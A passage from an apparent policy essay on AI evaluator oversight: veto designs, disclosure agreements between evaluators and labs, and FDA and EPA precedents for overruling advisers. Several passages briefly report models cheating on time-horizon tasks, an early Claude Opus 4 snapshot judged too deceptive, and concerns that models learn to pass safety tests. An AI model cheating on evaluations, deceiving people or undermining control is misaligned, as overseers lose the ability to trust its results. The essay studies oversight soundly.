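The science of evaluation may not be good enough to make recommendations binding. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list assumptions that evaluations depend on: that evaluators have thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks represent the real danger, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They think many such assumptions cannot yet be well justified, and they want regulation to make developers state and defend them. METR, for example, estimated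 GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and 71 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts. If a law had blocked any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, this scoring choice would have determined whether OpenAI could sell the model.

Weak science is also a reason to doubt the developer's claim that a model is safe. If nobody can show whether it is, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A veto that requires proof of danger favours release, while the release gate favours caution, because regulators could demand more tests or safeguards until the evidence showed that the model was acceptably safe.

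IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that evaluators already lack the time and model access for rigorous tests. A veto might make this worse as long as access is voluntary, because few developers would invite in an organisation that could stop their launch. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry about letting evaluators take disputes to a government. Any law that gave evaluators a veto would therefore also have to guarantee them access.

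Voters cannot remove an evaluator, and a developer has no obvious way to appeal against its judgement. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers, not evaluators, should set the criteria for which risks justify intervention. Developers aren't accountable to voters either, so the lack of accountability is an argument for giving the decision to a public authority rather than leaving it with the developer. The public might well support that. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development, though supporting standards is not quite the same as supporting a veto.

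A veto could also change how evaluators behave. An evaluator would be blamed for letting through a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone would notice if it wrongly stopped a useful one, so it would have a strong reason to become more cautious. If the eager-to-warn evaluator described earlier objected to half of all safe models instead of 40%, the loss per 1,000 models would rise from 405 to 500, and giving it a veto would achieve nothing.

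Companies would put pressure on an evaluator that could block a product worth billions, and Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by the industry and by ideology. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* raises the concern that privileged groups will come to dominate veto bodies, and proposes fixed quotas for affected communities. Quotas might make a body more representative, but they would not give its members the expertise to tell whether a model was deceiving them.

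Finally, a developer may take less care if someone else has the last word, an effect economists have studied. The developer's staff could stop looking for problems once they know an evaluator will look, and could treat the evaluator's approval as proof that they have done enough.

### What the economics of authority implies

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision. In their model, two people have to choose a project. Some projects are terrible, and each person can work to find out which are good. If the person with the right to decide learns nothing, they do better to accept the other person's proposal than to guess. The other person then has real authority without formal authority. The European Medicines Agency looks like an example, because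 the European Commission usually adopts its opinions.

The model also predicts how hard each side will work. If the developer has the right to decide and finds the answer by itself 75% of the time, the evaluator's work can affect the decision only the other 25% of the time. If the evaluator has the right to decide, its work affects the decision whenever it finds the answer, and the developer's work matters only when the evaluator finds nothing. Giving the evaluator authority should therefore make it work harder and the developer work less. At present this would probably be a bad trade, since the developer has far more staff and better access.

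Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. In the model, someone who knows nothing defers to the adviser or does nothing, but an AI developer that knows nothing tends to release. Evaluators therefore have less real authority than the model suggests, which strengthens the case for giving them some formal authority. The model also assumes full authority, and a veto is weaker than that. The developer still chooses what to build and has to get it past the evaluator, so it has a reason to keep testing.

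Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) examines whether someone who knows little should take an expert's advice or let the expert decide. The expert knows the right answer but prefers a somewhat different one. Because the expert is tempted to exaggerate, the listener discounts the advice, and information is lost. In a standard version, the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expert prefers an answer higher by a fixed bias, and the loss is the square of the error. With a bias of 0.1, the average loss is 0.01 if the expert decides and about 0.031 if the expert only advises. Letting the expert decide remains better until the bias reaches about 0.29.

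For AI, Dessein's result seems to favour making recommendations binding when the evaluator has only a small bias. But the expert in Dessein's model knows everything relevant and cannot prove any of it. An AI evaluator usually doesn't know how valuable the product is, and the developer can often rerun the evaluator's tests, so less information is lost when the evaluator only advises. The result applies best to judgements that are hard to check, such as how likely a model is to deceive people in untested situations.

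The result can also support leaving the decision to the developer. If the public knows little, the developer is the best-informed expert, and the public should let it decide as long as the developer's bias is small. Dessein also considers letting the expert propose an action while the less informed side keeps a veto, which is usually worse than letting the expert decide unless their interests conflict very strongly. An evaluator that can block a release is in a similar position to the side with the veto, although it has some information of its own. This suggests reserving vetoes for risks where the developer's interests and the public's conflict most, such as harms far larger than the company could pay for.

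### Designs between advice and a veto

The next table compares several rules, using the original error rates and the 5% prior. It assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. Under the temporary hold, one objection delays the release while another evaluator tests the model, and the developer then decides for itself whether to release it. The delay does a tenth as much harm as holding back a safe model for good.

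| Rule | Unsafe models released per 1,000 | Safe models held back for good | Loss | Loss if holding back a safe model costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, advice only | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| One evaluator with a veto | 10 | 95 | 195 | 575 |
| Either of two evaluators can veto | 2 | 180.5 | 201 | 923 |
| Two evaluators must agree to veto | 18 | 9.5 | 190 | 228 |
| Two of three evaluators must agree | 5.2 | 26.6 | 79 | 185 |
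| Temporary hold and a second test | 18 | 9.5 | 198 | 270 |

The temporary hold does almost as well as a single evaluator's veto in the original example, and much better when holding back a safe model would be a large loss. The hold works because the second test changes the developer's own calculation. If both evaluators object, the chance that the model is unsafe rises to about 77%, and even a developer that bears only a fifth of the harm will not release it. If the second evaluator finds no problem, the chance falls to just under 9%, and release is the right decision for everyone.

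A 30-day hold is still a burden, since Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading companies release a new model about every two months, and the hold would take up half of that time. For disputed findings, they suggest a panel of other evaluators, paid for from a pooled fund and modelled on the independent expert reviews that Britain's financial regulator can order. Such a panel could do the second test, and the developer would not choose its members.

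Requiring several evaluators to agree protects developers against one unusually nervous or hostile evaluator. The embedded organisations that AI Evaluator Forum asks for could serve as these evaluators. But if three evaluators used the same tests and made the same mistakes, requiring two of them to agree would work no better than giving one a veto. Specialists may also be unable to confirm each other's warnings, for example if one is a virologist and another is an expert on deception.

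Letting any one evaluator block a release is appropriate only for extreme dangers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar veto for states that jointly approve the rules built into AI chips. It suggests that giving each state a veto could be desirable because AI development would then need the consent of all the major parties. It also describes a fallback in which chips return to stricter basic rules if the parties cannot agree. The fallback is easier for a model release because customers can keep using the previous model.

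Limiting the veto to named dangers would partly answer the objection about accountability, because legislators would write the list. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The event would have to be able to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold should keep false alarms rare, but "imminent" could exclude almost any warning that arrives early enough to be useful. Apollo's objection to the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 would not have qualified, since Apollo thought the model too weak to cause a catastrophe. A list also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. Kalkar and colleagues object that it neglects more common harms too, although a veto is hardest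 to justify for those.

A temporary hold may not be enough when the risk is a catastrophe. A developer that bears only 2% of the harm has a threshold of about 83%, so it would release even after two evaluators had objected. Someone else needs the power to refuse the release, and a regulator is a better choice than the evaluator because it can weigh the benefits, hear the developer's side and answer to a court. The evaluator can then concentrate on the evidence. The regulator will need its own experts, or it will approve whatever the evaluator recommends.

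The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the hold expires, a slow or understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through, but if it continues, the regulator can block a release indefinitely without giving a reason. A workable compromise would let the hold expire for most risks, continue it for the few named catastrophic ones, and give the developer the right to ask a court to order a decision.

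## Making disagreement public

A developer can release a model against an evaluator's advice without the public finding out. The evaluator usually works under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer often writes the only public account of the tests. Publication rules therefore affect how much the advice counts, because a developer that expects the public to read an objection has more reason to address it before launch.

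### Who disagrees with whom

When an evaluator publicly disagrees with a developer, outsiders learn that the evidence allows a less favorable reading than the company's. They usually can't tell who is right, but they know which claim to question. For example, METR objected to the phrase "less than two" in Anthropic's August risk report.

Disagreement among evaluators shows how much the answer depends on whom the developer asked. In the earlier example of a second test, the chance that the model was unsafe was about 77% if both evaluators objected, just under 9% if only one did, and about 0.3% if neither did. If the developer writes only that "external evaluators tested the model" in the system card, readers can't tell which of these results occurred.

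Staff at the same evaluator can disagree too. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the November study of Anthropic judged that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. "Most" could describe a vote of nine to one or five to four, and an FDA committee would have published the count.

The developer's own staff may disagree with its leaders. Employees know the model better than any outside evaluator does, and they risk their careers by objecting, so their open dissent is strong evidence of a problem. Because the same risk may keep others quiet, silence is only weak evidence that there is no problem. The FDA has sometimes published this kind of dispute. When it approved eteplirsen in 2016, it released internal memos in which senior reviewers argued that the drug had not been shown to work and Janet Woodcock, head of the drug centre, overruled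 them. Readers could see that the agency's scientists, like its committee, had been divided.

In its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. An evaluator could then reveal that the safety team shared its worries, but the company would not have to reveal that its leaders had rejected the safety team's advice.

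### How FDA committees disclose

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most federal advisory committees to meet in public. The FDA announces each meeting in advance and posts the briefing papers at least two business days before it. The company and the agency's reviewers each present their case, so anyone can compare the two before the committee votes. The FDA can remove trade secrets from the papers and close part of a meeting to protect them.

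Members of the public can speak at the meeting before the committee discusses the evidence and votes. Each member states their vote and reasons on the record, and the agency publishes a transcript. The reasons can matter more than the count. For example, the advisers who backed the melanoma drug RP1 accepted many of the FDA's criticisms, which the 10 to 3 vote alone did not show.

FDA committee members used to vote aloud, one after another. The agency became concerned that early votes were swaying later ones, and its 2008 guidance recommended that everyone vote at once and explain their votes afterwards.

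Suppose a committee has 13 members, each of whom privately reaches the right answer 70% of the time. Their mistakes are unrelated, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. If they all vote at once, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn, and each counts the earlier votes as evidence, going with their own view if the evidence balances. If the first two vote yes, a third member who leans towards no is outweighed two to one and votes yes. Everyone after that also votes yes, whatever their own view, so the later votes add no information. The majority is then right only about 84% of the time. The vote is also unanimous in 58% of cases, compared with about 1% when everyone votes at once, so a 13 to 0 result may reflect the judgement of only two members.

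Real members hear the same evidence and discuss it for hours before voting, so the effect should be smaller in practice. *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), by Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord, uses individual votes from before and after the change and finds evidence that members followed earlier voters under the old procedure. The estimate depends on a statistical model of how members decide, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted if they had gone first.

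A developer with several embedded evaluators could easily copy the new procedure. Each evaluator would write down its recommendation and reasons before seeing anyone else's, including the developer's.

### What AI evaluators may publish

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. The informal understanding seems to have worked, though METR's findings were fairly favourable, so OpenAI had little reason to break it.

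The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had less control. None had the right to approve the public report, though each saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. However, each could remove any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the exercise without public notice before it had approved any disclosure, so readers can't tell whether any companies besides these four started.

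In October 2026, Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over METR's review of the August risk report. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's team inside the company can publish its conclusions whether or not Anthropic likes them. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

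OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

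The most unusual clause bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If it has no such proof and OpenAI refuses to attest, readers learn only that OpenAI refused an attestation and that Apollo's conclusions about monitoring are weaker as a result. The clause has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for hearsay. But what people say may be the only evidence of whether managers pressed a team to approve a model early, or why they rejected a fix. The clause therefore gives OpenAI the most control over evidence of disagreement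 between its staff and its leaders.

| Arrangement | Developer's control | Evaluator's rights |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | Free use of public information |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Companies could remove their own non-public information or leave silently | Final say over the rest of the text |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrow redactions | Publication without a veto |
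| METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Requests for redaction, and attestation of what staff say | Can explain the effect of redactions and report a refused attestation |

The newer terms are better for readers than the old non-disclosure agreement, mainly because readers can find out when something important is missing. But Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agreements provide less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

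### The negotiations and the dismissals at OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) on 13 October. A month earlier, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Anthropic announced its terms two days after the report. It may have conceded some control during the talks, but anonymous accounts of private negotiations can't establish how much.

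The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Either could protect real secrets. But staff will speak less frankly about their managers when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator confined to one company cannot compare its practices with a rival's.

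OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, made frankness look even riskier. The company said on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

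Neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge the dismissals. OpenAI has not specified what information the researchers mishandled, though a company is entitled to enforce reasonable confidentiality rules. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because other employees may not know what they are allowed to share and may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible.

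AI Evaluator Forum's conditions only partly cover this. They include candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff and protection from retaliation for evaluators, but not for the staff. A developer could protect staff by stating in writing what they may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

### Two redactions compared

A simple test of a redaction is to ignore everything the developer removed and ask whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion.

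METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 gave readers most of what they needed to dispute its conclusion. METR estimated that the model had a time horizon of a little over two hours, which it considered far too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. Lucas Sato of METR later wrote that it had removed details and exact wording of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. Readers could still examine the measurement and dispute the inference from two hours to low risk. The only real gap was the checklist, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurances and readers had to accept METR's description of them.

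METR's November 2026 study of the pace of Anthropic's research fails the test because the company redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who would have interpreted it differently from METR has no way to know. The redacted evidence might show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

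Trusting METR is reasonable, but it has limits. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests. In a mature field, outsiders can rely on a certificate without seeing the evidence because experts agree on how to interpret such evidence. Publishing the evidence about AI risk could help experts reach that agreement.

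### Objections to disclosure

Trade secrets are the most serious obstacle to making disagreement public. The FDA can often withhold how a company makes a drug while showing whether the drug works. A person who had dealt with the AI companies told Reuters that in AI, the same information may matter both to competitors and to anyone judging the risk. The pace of Anthropic's research is one example.

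A British parliamentary committee is now testing whether this objection extends to confidential disclosure. On 27 November, it asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

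Byrne has the better argument in principle. Confidential readers could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals, if the committee can keep a secret and has someone who can interpret the data. Neither is guaranteed, and a second evaluator might be a better reader. The evaluator can also judge the redactions publicly. METR (2026) had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report for its March review, which assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to say routinely whether a redaction is material to their conclusions.

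Redactions could also expire. AI Evaluator Forum would allow them only for a limited time, and a training method that is valuable in November may be common knowledge a year later. The reasons for keeping evidence secret rarely justify keeping the evaluator's recommendation secret too, because a recommendation such as "Do not deploy this snapshot, because it deceives people too often" does not help a rival build anything.

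Some findings could help criminals or terrorists, which is the other reason Anthropic gives for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. An evaluator that has found a way to make a model help with a biological weapon should not publish the prompt. It can usually report that it succeeded, how often, and whether the developer has fixed the fault. If even that would lead attackers to search for the method, it can delay the report until the fault is fixed. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

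People may also give blander advice when they know it will become public. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee provides some evidence. Its members learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the Fed then began publishing them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, also found more conformity. But they found that inexperienced members prepared more thoroughly, and they judged the overall effect to be positive.

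METR has described something similar in its work on the Frontier Risk Report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and did not push back on every redaction. It attributed such choices partly to its need for good relations with the companies, which more secrecy would not remove. A better compromise is to keep working conversations private and publish each evaluator's final recommendation with its reasons. The Fed's experience suggests that publishing the conversations is what discourages dissent, though it can't show that publishing recommendations alone would be harmless.

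Developers also have reason to fear headlines that overstate findings. A journalist could have reported any one of the three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol without METR's warning that none was robust. "Twice as fast" is a catchier summary of the Anthropic study than one that mentions well-specified tasks and a wide range of estimates. But some headlines do include important qualifications. When Anthropic disclosed Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, TechCrunch's headline specified that the advice concerned an early version of the model.

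Anthropic attracted attention that a company that received the same advice but published a less candid system card would have avoided. If disclosure is voluntary, the most open developer will look the most dangerous. A common rule would remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to publish the recommendations it received, the version each evaluator tested and any objection unresolved at launch. The evaluator could write the summary itself, with the main caveat in the first sentence, where a reporter is most likely to see it.

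## Who answers when advice is overruled

Outsiders who learn that a developer released a model against advice may still have nobody to raise it with. Accountability for overruling an adviser requires a named person who made the decision, reasons that person gave at the time, a body able to judge those reasons, and consequences if the reasons are inadequate. These elements depend on one another, because people write careless reasons when they expect nobody to judge them, and a body can only object to bad reasons if it has no power to impose consequences.

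### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is probably the best-documented case of a regulator overruling its advisers. Biogen, the drug's maker, ran two large trials and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Biogen then analysed the fuller data and found that patients on the high dose in Study 302 had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but that Study 301 showed no benefit.

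On 6 November 2020, the FDA's neurology advisers voted on four questions about aducanumab. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* covers each one.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial support that? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
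| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, can Study 302 serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Many news reports described the last vote as ten members opposing approval, but the FDA never asked the committee whether to approve the drug. It also told the members to leave one argument aside. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, said at the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy, according to BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*. (A surrogate is an indirect measure that stands in for a benefit patients would notice.)

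Seven months later the FDA approved the drug on that basis. It used accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an effect on a surrogate, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chair in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*. The conflicting trials had left doubt about whether the drug helped patients, but it clearly reduced amyloid, and the FDA thought this reduction was reasonably likely to help them. Dunn acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval.

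The FDA had substantially the same evidence as its advisers, so its decision overruled them, but it did so by changing the question. The change was lawful, but the agency did not reconvene the advisers to ask whether clearing amyloid was likely to help patients, which they could have advised on. An AI developer could do the same by approving a release under one part of its safety framework after an evaluator had objected under another.

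Three members resigned within days: the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard. WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval* reports that they made up a third of the members from outside government. Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval* notes that Kesselheim had now seen the FDA overrule this committee twice by relying on a surrogate measure with an unproven link to patients' health. Kesselheim told BNN Bloomberg that the agency owed the nation a detailed justification. An FDA spokeswoman replied that the agency had considered the committee's input, the overall evidence and the lack of treatments.

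Kesselheim went on to co-write *Unwanted advice?* and the later count of committee votes by Daval and colleagues. Jon Bigelow, quoted in Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021* (2022), suggested that the authors might not be entirely impartial about aducanumab. Their counts come from public records that anyone can check, so his concern is a reason to be more cautious about their recommendations than about their numbers.

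### Who judged the FDA's reasons

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had more effect on aducanumab than any of the official inquiries. In April 2022 it decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials. It was not formally reviewing the FDA's approval, because it applies a different test, whether a treatment is "reasonable and necessary". But most of the likely patients were on Medicare, and few could pay for the drug themselves. Biogen had set a price of $56,000 a year and halved it within months, and the drug's sales in 2021 were only about $3 million.

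*Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* (Becker's Hospital Review) links the failed launch to the resignation of Biogen's chief executive. An update to *Aducanumab Setback?* (Gutis, 2020) reports that Biogen gave up the drug in early 2024, citing financial concerns, and ended its trials. One of those trials was the study meant to confirm a benefit, for which the FDA had allowed nine years. The drug therefore failed commercially before the advisers' doubts about whether it worked could be resolved.

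The inquiries looked at procedure. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, 2022) is based on 18 months of work by committee staff, who reviewed more than 500,000 documents. They called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and found that the FDA had not followed its own rules for documenting contacts with Biogen (Aboulenein, 2022, *Congressional report*). The agency and the company had also written the advisory committee's briefing document together. The staff recommended better records of meetings and clearer rules for such joint documents, according to Roll Call.

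The health department's inspector general did not publish its findings until January 2025. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) covers 24 drugs and identifies problems with three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or its advisers. Aducanumab and Makena have since left the market, and eteplirsen's confirmatory trial is late (Policy & Medicine, 2025). The inspectors singled out these drugs because of their problems, so the three cases are not a fair estimate of how often such concerns prove right.

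The inspectors found no malfeasance or systemic failure, according to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025). They made two recommendations. The FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies, but refused to set criteria that would send more applications to its internal council on accelerated approval.

Dunn signed the aducanumab memo, so the decision had a named decider, and he promptly gave his reasons. Those reasons were open to criticism because they rested on an argument the advisers had not considered, but no body could both judge them and reverse the decision. The committee's members could only resign, and Congress and the inspector general reported after the drug's commercial fate was largely or entirely settled. The severe consequences fell on Biogen rather than on the agency that had overruled its advisers.

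### An overruling that later evidence supported

The FDA's approval of selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, turned out better. In February 2019 the agency's cancer advisers voted to delay a decision until results were available from BOSTON, a randomised trial. The existing evidence came from a trial without a comparison group, in which about a quarter of patients with very advanced disease responded to the drug and side effects were often serious. The FDA approved selinexor that July anyway, for patients who had exhausted nearly every other treatment.

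In the BOSTON trial, reported in 2020, patients who took selinexor with two standard drugs went a median of 13.9 months before their disease progressed or they died, compared with 9.5 months for patients on the standard drugs alone. That December the FDA extended the approval to people at an earlier stage of the disease. The trial supports the agency's judgement that the drug works, but it doesn't fully settle the original dispute, because its patients were less ill and took selinexor in a combination.

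Olaparib, which the FDA also approved against advice to wait, shows how later evidence can support both sides. In 2014 the advisers wanted to see a trial of the drug as maintenance treatment for ovarian cancer, which eventually succeeded. But the FDA had approved olaparib for a different group, women who had already had at least three rounds of chemotherapy. AstraZeneca withdrew that use in 2022, after another trial suggested that these patients might live longer on chemotherapy.

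The outcome of a single release is a poor test of whether the developer was right to overrule an evaluator. In the earlier example with a 0.5% prior, an objection raised the chance that a model was unsafe to about 4%, and the developer was right to release it. About one such release in 26 would still go wrong. A reviewer who judged only by outcomes would blame the developer for that release, even though the decision was good, and might praise it for the other 25 even if it had never read the evaluator's report. To judge the decision fairly, the reviewer needs to know what the developer believed at the time and why.

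### What a court can do with stated reasons

States, companies and health groups can go to the federal appeals court in Washington to challenge the EPA's explanations for departing from the advice of its air-quality committee, CASAC. The judges decide whether the agency dealt with the evidence and explained its choice rationally, but they don't choose the pollution limit.

Court review can make a difference when an agency overrules its advisers. In 2006 the EPA kept the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its scientific advisory committee, CASAC, had recommended 13 to 14. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained how 15 would protect the public, including vulnerable groups such as children, and told it to reconsider. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in December 2012, but a new administration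 had taken office by then, so the ruling may not have been the only cause. The court also left the old limit in force in the meantime, and the correction came six years after the EPA overruled CASAC, far longer than most AI models take to become obsolete.

The EPA won the main point in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), a challenge to the ozone limit it had set above CASAC's recommended range. CASAC had not made clear how much of that range rested on science and how much on a policy judgement about how cautious to be, and the court gave the agency more freedom to disagree about policy than about science. If an AI evaluator states its measurements, risk estimate and recommendation separately, the developer has to say which of them it rejects and can't dismiss the whole objection as a difference in values.

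Without a realistic prospect of review, the same kind of duty produces formulaic explanations, such as the FDA's one-sentence explanation for not consulting a committee on lecanemab. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Increasingly Reluctant to Seek Input From External Experts* (2022) argues that the agency has abused its discretion over when to consult and that Congress should limit it. The duty did not prevent the fall in consultation, perhaps partly because hardly anyone can sue. The drug's maker is content with an approval, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who objected to the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone had no standing to challenge them. People at risk from an AI model would probably face the same obstacle unless a law gave them, or a public official, the right to sue.

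### "Comply or explain" in company law

Since the 1990s, companies listed in Britain have had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't. Many other countries have copied the rule. A company might explain, for example, why the same person is both chairman and chief executive. Shareholders are supposed to judge the explanation and can sell their shares or vote against the directors.

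Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. In a 2009 study across the European Union for the European Commission, the consultancy RiskMetrics also found that more than 60% of the explanations it examined were insufficient.

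Shareholders did not police departures from the code very well. In *"Comply or Explain"*, Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li (2006) looked at large British companies that repeatedly departed from it. Investors seemed to tolerate this when the share price was doing well, and paid little attention to the merits of the explanation. AI developers' investors would be even worse judges, because they profit from a release and bear little of the harm it might do to others.

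Good explanations, however, carry information. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with a genuine reason for departing from the code outperformed the others, including those that complied fully. Well-run companies may simply write better explanations, so this doesn't show that departing from the code helped them. But it is a good reason not to treat every departure as misconduct, and to have someone read the explanations and say whether they are sound.

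### Where an AI evaluator can take an objection

Charnock and colleagues propose a version of "comply or explain" for embedded assessments. The evaluator's reports would list the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed, and the developer would publish its reasons for declining any of them. The research on company codes suggests that many of these reasons would be boilerplate. The evaluator could address this with little effort by grading each reason as adequate or inadequate in its next report, with a sentence on why.

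If the developer's answer is poor, the evaluator needs someone else to raise the concern with. METR's report on its 2026 pilot at Anthropic described no formal route for this, though Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation route, and the people and bodies on it differ considerably in what they can do.

| Who hears the objection | What they can do | Main weakness |
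|---|---|---|
| Senior safety officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Oversee the company's response | May have reasons to play down the problem, or too little authority to delay a launch |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | Belongs to a foundation that owns a large stake in the company |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect most of the directors | Has to act through the board, which is slow for a single release |
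| Government body | Investigate and, where the law allows, order changes | Developers may not invite evaluators who can report them |

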